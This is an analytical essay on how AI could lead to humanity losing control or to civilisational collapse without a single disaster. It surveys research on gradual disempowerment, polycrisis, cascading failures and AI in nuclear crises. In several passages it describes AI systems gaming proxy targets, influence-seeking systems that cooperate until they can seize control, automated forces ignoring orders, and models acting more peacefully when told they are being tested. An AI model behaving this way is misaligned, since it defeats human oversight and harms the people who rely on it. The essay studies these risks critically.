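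## Can people lose control with no disaster at all?

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future while AI systems do roughly what people ask and most people get richer. A company's owners can lose control of it in much the same way, without a theft or a boardroom coup. If they leave more decisions to managers every year, they may end up not understanding the business well enough to overrule anyone.

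### Getting what you can measure

Paul Christiano gave an early account of this in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Training keeps whatever scores well, so Christiano expects machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure and only slightly better at reaching other goals.

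People would give AI systems measurable goals that stand in for what they want. For example, a police force might aim to reduce complaints about crime. At first this works, because preventing burglaries does reduce complaints. Once the force has made the easy improvements, the simplest way to lower the number further may be to hide its failures or discourage people from complaining. Companies that aim at profit could similarly drift from serving their customers to manipulating them.

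The DeepMind reviewers objected that people might keep correcting the targets, and Christiano expects people to do so for a while, perhaps by replacing the count of complaints with a survey of victims. Eventually, he thinks, society becomes too complicated for unaided people to find better targets, so they use machine learning for that too, and that system needs a measurable target of its own. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields. The story depends heavily on that claim, though people who can't follow how an automated police force works may still notice that someone has burgled their house.

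The story begins without malice but doesn't stay that way. By the end, Christiano's companies make money through extortion and theft, and a system that extorts money coerces people whether or not it is hostile to them.

### The production web

Andrew Critch puts competition at the centre of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story:

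1. Software companies sell tools that manage staff and recommend profitable decisions. Firms that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than firms with human managers.
3. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The last workers leave with generous retirement packages.
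4. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers, and regulators can't follow what the firms are doing.
5. People realise that the firms no longer serve them, but they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

In one of Critch's variations, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance to countries with lax ones. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards automation no matter who carries it out. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if the people at the front change or one person wanders off for a moment. As in the farmland scenario, correcting a single company wouldn't prevent the catastrophe.

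But competition alone doesn't explain the last step. A fully automated company could compete as hard as any other and still pay its profits to shareholders, who would spend some of the money on food and clean water. Critch supposes that training has tuned the companies' real goals for productive business rather than for the good of the owners. The production web scenario therefore requires either some misalignment or owners who have lost control of their companies.

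### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and perhaps more because these systems can't run without people. An employer needs workers who are fit to work, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks who are willing to cooperate. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do nearly everything that institutions need from people, and do it better or more cheaply, the institutions lose a reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden improvement in AI.

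Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody wants your work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to do other work, but AI may be able to do that other work too. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would then lose business to one that didn't. Governments also tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI, and young people may not train for jobs they expect to disappear.

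Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people have more money than ever but influence a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, as in the farmland scenario, and people can't afford basic necessities.

Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it usually died out with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and respond to ideas themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but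 it survived partly because machines could reproduce it easily, whether or not it was good for people.

States rely on their citizens for taxes, policing, defence and the everyday working of the law. If obedient machines replaced the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, a government would have less to fear from unpopularity, even if nobody had plotted a coup. Competition could push states towards this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators. It also suggests that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control, because human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war.

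Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same kind of influence can do harm just as effectively. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Fixing one problem can also create another. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income instead, people become dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. If the state controls AI-made culture to protect its citizens from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe.

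### When wages no longer fund the state

The best existing comparison is with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have less reason to look after their people, and that the same would be true of a state funded by taxing AI.

Suppose a country taxes wages and profits at 30%. Over several decades, its national income triples, but AI does most of the work and total wages fall by three quarters. The figures in the table are invented. All but the last row are in billions of dollars a year.

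| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 855 |
| Total revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue lost if half of all workers strike for a year | 30% | 2.5% |

The government can easily afford to be kind. Workers' take-home pay has fallen from 420 to 105, so the government could pay them the missing 315 and still have 585 left, almost twice its old budget.

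But people now have much less power to make the government pay. A strike by half the workforce used to cost it at least 30% of its revenue, and more if profits fell too. Now the same strike would cost 2.5%, while cancelling the payments would save 35%. If ten AI companies of equal size earned all the profits, one moving abroad would take 9.5% of the revenue with it, nearly four times as much as the strike, so a finance minister would have good reason to put that company's demands ahead of the strikers'.

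The example leaves out voting, which doesn't depend on who pays tax. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's institutions matter as well as its income. But Norway still needs citizens to staff its police and army, whereas the state Kulveit and colleagues imagine would not. *Position* urges governments to pass the new tax while they still have an incentive to. That might secure a good starting arrangement, but the tax would make the state depend more on AI companies for money.

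### Would faithful AI systems prevent it?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks most of the danger disappears if AI systems are well aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave a small group of people in charge. If alignment were solved, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would have honest, superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reasons to listen. Davidson guesses that a catastrophe in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as one caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

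In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit says that whether people keep control depends on whom the AI serves. An AI that belongs to a government department would serve the department, and the minister might do little more than sign what it produced. Making it serve the minister or the president personally would turn a republic into something closer to a dictatorship, which other people would resist. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AI's goals.

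Another of the paper's authors argues, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even faithful AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to act together. Suppose two rival companies each have an honest AI adviser. If both keep human managers checking the AI's decisions, each earns 3. If both drop the checks, price cuts wipe out the savings and costly errors leave each with 2. If only one drops them, it takes the other's customers and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. Each company earns more without the checks whatever its rival does, and an honest adviser would have to tell it so.

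The advisers might avoid this if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to keep the checks for as long as the other does. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). It therefore has reason to keep the promise if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Davidson expects such cooperation to work because few countries and companies lead in AI. It would work much less well if breaking the promise once could put a rival out of business for good, or if nobody could tell who had broken it. Davidson points out that one country's AI couldn't verify another's promises without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country might refuse to allow.

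The co-author who raised this objection isn't sure of it, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Nobody has the evidence to answer that yet. So good alignment would greatly reduce the risk but might not remove it. If Davidson is right that a few people would stay in charge, everyone else would still have lost their influence, much as they would after a successful coup.

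### Would ownership, votes or law keep people in charge?

Davidson objects to the economic part of the argument on the grounds that machines don't earn wages, so all income could go to the people who own them. Davidson adds that governments could tax any income AI systems did earn at more than 50%. Skilled AI investors could also manage people's savings.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though they started with most of the wealth. Owners keep their share of an economy only if their investments grow as fast as the economy does. Suppose people's savings grow by 10% a year while an AI-driven economy grows by 20%. After 20 years they are 6.7 times as rich, but their share of total wealth has fallen to

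(1.10 / 1.20)²⁰ ≈ 18%

of what it was. This could happen if the best investments were closed to them. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson answers that such barriers would hold back AI systems too, and would mainly enrich the people who were allowed to invest. That seems right, but it is little comfort to anybody without savings.

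Ownership can also become a formality. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, which collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The history of the monarchy therefore shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost without a fight.

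Lawyers have suggested ways to keep ownership meaningful. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that people would own and AI agents would act through. An owner would have reason to stop an AI that spent the company's money on its own goals. This protects people only while owners can tell what their companies are doing, and in the production web even board members can't.

Voters could still change the government through elections, but they need to understand what they are voting on. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI to advise on laws, write them and explain what they mean. Davidson sees no harm in that if the AI is well aligned, and thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions away from a system that would make them better. This is a fair objection to treating all delegation as a loss of control, since patients who leave a decision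 to a good doctor still control their health as long as they can change doctors.

### Why wouldn't people notice and stop it?

Davidson thinks gradual change gives people time to study the problem and respond, with powerful AI to help them. A coup or a sudden takeover might leave them no time.

But the early stages might not feel like a problem. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists, wages rise for years as AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Workers would have little reason to protest while wages were rising, and by the time wages fell, a strike would no longer have much effect. People may also lose the skills they would need to take back the work. Sahoo (2026), as summarised in *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a cycle in which people delegate because they are less efficient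 than AI, lose ability through lack of practice and become less able to resist.

Christiano expects some people to object anyway. He predicts that populist reform movements will mostly aim at the wrong things, and that some countries will slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that this picture of society is far too passive because Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on its use. Jedlička also expects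 the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes one smooth, worldwide decline unlikely.

Fear of superhuman AI might change events before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. For example, a government facing mass protests might halt AI development and so prevent the future the protesters feared.

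The criticism is fair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* covers why resistance would fail in much more depth than who would resist. But resistance also has to succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen its targets. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI surveillance could stop unrest before it grew, and that countries which gave up the economic benefits of AI could lose influence to those that didn't. Differences between countries therefore help mainly if the cautious ones can keep up or persuade the others to join them. Jedlička concludes only that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden upheaval interrupted them, and that nobody can predict which side would win.

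*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on their assumption that institutions serve people fairly well today. If institutions serve people less well than that, people have less influence to lose, but they also start with weaker means of defending it.

### What people have handed over so far

The largest study of dependence on AI, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really theirs or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. Some users had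 Claude write all their romantic messages, sent them unchanged and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common in feedback that users sent to Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who sent feedback may have changed. They also found that users rated these conversations more favorably than average. This matters for Davidson's hope for honest assistants, because companies that train AI on what people like in the moment may produce assistants that flatter users. Davidson's own attempt to make the gradual scenario convincing relies on customers who prefer not to hear the truth.

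The study falls far short of showing that humanity is losing control. It measured how single conversations might affect one company's users, usually without data on what happened afterwards, and did not examine companies or governments. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study describes the larger scenario as more permanent and pervasive than anything it measured.

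There is less evidence about institutions. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, but a politician who gets help with a speech still decides how to vote. AI's growing share of the research at AI companies matters more because it affects what later systems will be like, but as far as outsiders can tell, managers can still stop a project.

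Employment should eventually provide a clearer test. When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, the share of US GDP that went to workers had stayed near 60% for over a century, so the central economic change they predict had not begun to show. Individual layoffs are weak evidence, because a company that blames AI may be covering for bad business decisions, as Jedlička also suggests. Even a large fall in employment wouldn't prove the theory, because people who don't work can still have political influence, as pensioners do. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would provide better evidence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.

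### What has to go wrong for years

Gradual disempowerment does not require malice, omnipotence or a single accident. It can begin with managers and ministers handing over their work to AI for ordinary reasons. If people later tried to take back control, a government or company might use force to stop them, but people might also depend on AI too heavily to try.

The scenario needs very capable AI. Systems at the level of human experts would be enough if they were cheap and numerous, but they would have to replace people in nearly every important job, including policing and physical work. Robots can't yet do all of this work. The scenario also needs competition so strong that those who keep people in charge lose out, and rivals who can't agree to stop.

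Most of all, this scenario requires people to keep failing to correct the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. All three safeguards would have to fail for the disempowerment to be permanent.

The likelihood of losing control without a disaster depends on whether correction gets harder with time. Suppose society has a 20% chance each year of changing course. The chance that it fails to do so for 30 years is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that growing dependence on AI halves the yearly chance every five years, from 20% in the first five years to 10% in the next five and so on. The chance of 30 years of failure is then about 12%, roughly a hundred times higher. Davidson's optimism fits the constant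 rate, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument fits the falling one. In the falling case, more than three quarters of society's chance of changing course comes in the first five years, when wages may still be rising and few people see a reason to change.

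## Can many smaller failures add up to a collapse?

Gradual disempowerment can happen while most people live comfortably. In other scenarios, AI does plenty of visible damage, but no single event would be enough to make society collapse. These include accumulated crises, cascading failures of automated systems and some wars between states. They are easy to imagine because they consist largely of power cuts, lies, panics and mistakes, but it is harder to explain why people wouldn't rebuild afterwards.

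### A storm in 2040

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive from an accumulative route to catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or does damage that humanity can't undo. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening society until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, from emissions that each seem minor.

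A superintelligence could damage almost every part of society from one starting point. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage one area, such as the job market or the news, and the harm spreads because those areas depend on one another.

Kasirzadeh's worked scenario takes place in 2040, after years of decline. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack power grids through hacked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Democracies have adopted the kind of mass surveillance once associated with dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then the collapse begins:

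1. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids blacks out three continents.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and riots follow.
3. Years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors as conditions change around them.
5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

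The cyberattack is malicious, but a solar storm or a faulty software update could also cause huge blackouts. By 2040 this society is so weakened that any of many different shocks would make it collapse. Some of the earlier damage comes from propagandists and criminals, but mass unemployment and unstable markets don't require them. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on malice or a single accident. It requires AI that can replace a great many workers, but not a superintelligence.

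### More than the sum of the harms

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar case with fewer predictions. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes a world in which many governments and companies share power, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goals without limit. The model's three claims are that AI causes several kinds of harm, that these harms interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result is a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

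The harms are familiar ones, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Most are far too small to be catastrophes. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack, WannaCry, cost the UK's National Health Service £92 million, a tiny fraction of its budget. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim about interaction, which Bales supports with four ways in which some harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with others:

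- Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust money, staff and public morale, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people could buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them.
- Disinformation could keep people from agreeing on what the problem is.

A small model shows how this could work. Suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year. Cyberattacks do 6 units and unrest does 7, so the country can cope with either alone. Together they do 13, which leaves 3 units unrepaired after the first year. Suppose also that each unrepaired unit reduces the following year's repairs by half a unit. Then

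next backlog = backlog + damage − (10 − backlog/2),

and the backlog grows from 3 to 7.5 in the second year and to 14.25 in the third.

If the unrest ends after two years and only the cyberattacks continue, the country can still repair 6.25 units a year, slightly more than the attacks destroy, and it slowly recovers. If the unrest ends after three years, the country can repair fewer than 3 units a year, and the backlog keeps growing even though the attacks are no worse than the ones it used to handle easily. The numbers are invented, but they show how a society could pass a point after which it can't recover alone. With outside help worth 8 units a year, the country would clear the backlog within three years even in the second case.

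Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might strengthen governments. He leaves these effects out because he wants to describe how things could go badly wrong, and he doesn't claim that this is the most probable future. Jedlička complains of one-sided feedback in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's work, but public reactions can add to harm as well as reduce it. Jedlička's own example of how beliefs shape events is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

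### Normal accidents

These crises build up over years, but a breakdown can also take minutes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In a *complex* system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture has little effect on anything else.

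Perrow's best-known example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pumps stopped, closed valves blocked the water from the backup pumps, and a relief valve stuck open. A control room light indicated that the relief valve had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling. People could have handled any one of these faults, but nobody had planned for the combination. In Perrow's view, extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

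Other researchers have replied that well-trained crews run some complex, tightly coupled systems, such as aircraft carriers, with very few disasters. Perrow's theory explains how accidents happen better than it predicts how often they will.

Automated systems that act on one another's outputs within seconds fit the theory well. In May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of American share value in minutes. An exchange's software then made the system less tightly coupled by halting trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

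How far a failure spreads depends on how many others it sets off. If each failure causes R more on average, and R is below 1, a single initial failure leads to about

1 / (1 − R)

failures in total. That makes 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the chain may continue until few working systems remain. Connecting more systems or removing human checks tends to raise R, while pauses and manual controls lower it.

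### A cascade with influence-seeking AI

The second part of *What failure looks like* combines this kind of cascade with misalignment. Christiano thinks training could easily produce AI systems that seek influence. Like Cotra's Alex, these systems behave well at first, and gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails badly, for instance when an automated company disappears with the money, and people deal with it. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would show them how vulnerable they have become.

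Eventually society depends on so many of these systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then disrupts a few of them. Their failures create conditions that other systems weren't trained on, so those fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what is left than from cooperating, so they stop behaving as people intended.

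Without the influence-seeking, this would be a normal accident on a huge scale, and people could switch off the faulty machines and start again. Christiano says the key difference is that afterwards there would still be powerful systems that people probably can't get rid of. The scenario doesn't depend on a single accident, since many different shocks could start the cascade, but it does assume something that works like harmful intent.

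The story also assumes more machine power than it first appears to. A commenter on *What failure looks like* objects that readers come away thinking it has no robot armies, even though AI systems in conflict with humanity would need military force that people couldn't overcome. Christiano's quieter version makes this clearer, because military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

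### War without an aggressor

Two states can drift into war while each tries only to defend itself. When one builds up its forces for protection, the other may see preparations for an attack and build up its own. AI could make this worse because each side might rush unreliable systems into service for fear of falling behind, and let machines make decisions faster to keep up with the other side's. That would leave less time to check whether a warning was real.

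False alarms are much more dangerous when relations are already tense. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. If leaders think the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, an alarm should raise their estimate to only about 1%. In a crisis, when they already put the chance at one in a hundred, the same alarm should raise it to 91%. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A machine programmed to retaliate immediately would have left no time for that judgement.

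In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time, announcing what they intended to do and then privately choosing an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

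Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, including surrender. They reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

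Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Payne gives that figure for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) does the same. The design may also have encouraged aggression, because Payne made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks and every game ended with a winner.

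*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint with a simpler test. The researchers put 151 scenarios, in many variations, to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8% and 23% of the time, and a strike less than 2% of the time. But when the researchers asked exactly the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once could therefore get alarming advice by chance. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether human advisers would do better.

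Tests may also make models look more peaceful than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two AI-led nuclear states and argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate.

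According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If these states keep their word, AI will influence a nuclear war mainly through its advice and warnings. Such a war wouldn't require ill will or an aggressor, but it would require a conditional intent to harm, because nuclear deterrence is a threat to kill people in response to an attack, and someone has to be ready to carry out that threat or build a machine that will.

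### Why would the damage be permanent?

Societies have recovered from terrible disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered in roughly two centuries. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and among the world's richest countries a few decades later. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why societies would not recover from the next disaster.

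Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a wider disaster, and it might leave no undamaged country able to send help, which determined the outcome in the repair model. But it doesn't explain why the damage would last. The world's economies recovered from Covid, partly because scientists in different countries shared data and developed vaccines within a year.

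A collapse would also cut many of the connections through which the damage had spread. Suppose it left ten separate regions, each with an even chance of rebuilding within a century. If their chances were independent, all ten would fail only

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

of the time. A permanent global collapse therefore needs something that keeps every region from recovering, such as a ruined climate or an opponent that stops people from rebuilding.

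Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could have a permanent result: an extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of control to AI systems, or a takeover. An AI would need less capability to defeat a weak and divided society than a healthy one.

These would explain permanence, but only by turning the polycrisis into another scenario, with all of that scenario's assumptions. Bales openly drops his starting assumptions here, and the takeover route brings back the kind of AI he had excluded. The crises could also hinder a would-be ruler, since it is hard to control the world through governments that barely function. Bales suggests that states might first weaken and then fall to authoritarian coups that make them strong again, which is possible but adds another step.

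In *What failure looks like*, the influence-seeking systems help cause the collapse and then remain to prevent recovery. This is the most complete answer to the objection, but a collapse would damage these systems too. To outlast it, they would have to maintain themselves without willing human help, which takes almost as much power as an outright takeover.

Dependence on AI could slow recovery even if no machine opposed it. If nobody remembered how to run a power grid by hand, survivors would have to relearn it from manuals and old equipment. That might take decades, but slow recovery isn't permanent collapse. A nuclear war could do far more lasting damage, though RAND found no plausible way for one to kill everyone by itself.

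### Which versions end in recoverable disaster?

The table gives the ending that each version supports without help from another scenario.

| Version | Malice | Machine power | Trigger | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated crises | None needed, though attackers add to the damage | Many systems of limited or expert-level ability | Any of many shocks | Severe but probably recoverable disaster |
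| Cascade of ordinary faults | None | Limited systems with authority | Small faults that interact | Probably recoverable disaster |
| Cascade with influence-seeking AI | Something like harmful intent | Enough to survive the collapse and resist people | Any of many large shocks | Permanent disempowerment |
| Unintended war | Readiness to retaliate, without ill will | Limited systems with authority | Any of many clashes or false alarms | Enormous loss of life, with recovery likely but uncertain |

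Accumulated crises and cascades of ordinary faults come closest to needing no malice, omnipotence or single accident, but the papers describing them don't show that either would permanently end civilisation. They could still make that outcome more likely by weakening the governments and armies that would otherwise stop a coup or a takeover.

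## Does a scenario that assumes less become more likely?

The scenarios that assume the least (accumulated crises and cascades of ordinary faults) also have the mildest outcomes. A sceptic could argue that the familiar doom story is alarming because it features an evil, all-powerful machine, and that without one, the remaining scenarios may be too vague to test or too mild to worry about.

### Dropping a condition and replacing it

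A claim with fewer conditions can't be less probable than the same claim with more. Let T be "AI systems take permanent control from people" and M be "those systems hate people". Then

P(T and M) ≤ P(T),

because every future in which both are true is also a future in which T is true. People often get this wrong, since extra details make a story easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break for any reason at all must be at least as likely as a break that comes with an invasion.

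Dropping a condition from a scenario can't make it less likely, so anyone who gives a takeover by hateful machines a 1% chance must give a takeover by machines of any kind at least 1%. But repairing a scenario usually means replacing a condition with another. For example, an AI that isn't omnipotent needs people to go on trusting it, or depending on it, for years. We can't use the rule to compare the original scenario with the repaired one, because neither is just the other with a condition removed.

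Making the machine more realistic doesn't guarantee a more probable story, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that somebody builds an omnipotent machine with bad goals, and that disaster is then certain. The more realistic story needs only expert-level AI systems with bad goals, which might have a 20% chance, but it also needs society to go 30 years without correcting the problem. In the example for gradual disempowerment, the chance of 30 such years was about 0.1% if correction stayed equally easy and about 12% if it kept getting harder. The more realistic story therefore has a probability of 0.02% in the first case, which is lower than the original story's 0.1%, and 2.4% in the second.

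A claim also becomes more probable when it is less specific. AI will almost certainly contribute to some serious harm, but that prediction is too vague to be much use. A fair comparison looks at different ways of reaching the same outcome. By that standard, the sceptic is right about accumulated crises, which would not be permanent unless combined with another scenario, but wrong about gradual disempowerment, which would be as permanent as a violent takeover.

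### Carlsmith's six numbers

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put figures on a repaired scenario. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of the six claims in his argument about misaligned AI. He assumed each time that the earlier claims were true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
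|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build capable, planning, strategically aware AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
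| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth claim depends most on how powerful AI becomes. The first requires only AI that beats the best humans at some important tasks. By Carlsmith's comparison, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and countries recover from hurricanes. Pinker would dispute the step from there to permanent control over nearly everyone. A reader who shares his doubts and lowers the fifth probability from 40% to 4% gets a total of 0.5%, while one who expects human resistance to collapse and raises it to 80% gets 10%.

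Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in late 2026 might reasonably set the probabilities of the first two claims close to 100%. With the other four unchanged, the total rises to about 10%. Carlsmith had already raised his own total to over 10% in May 2022, though he gave no new figures for the separate claims in his note.

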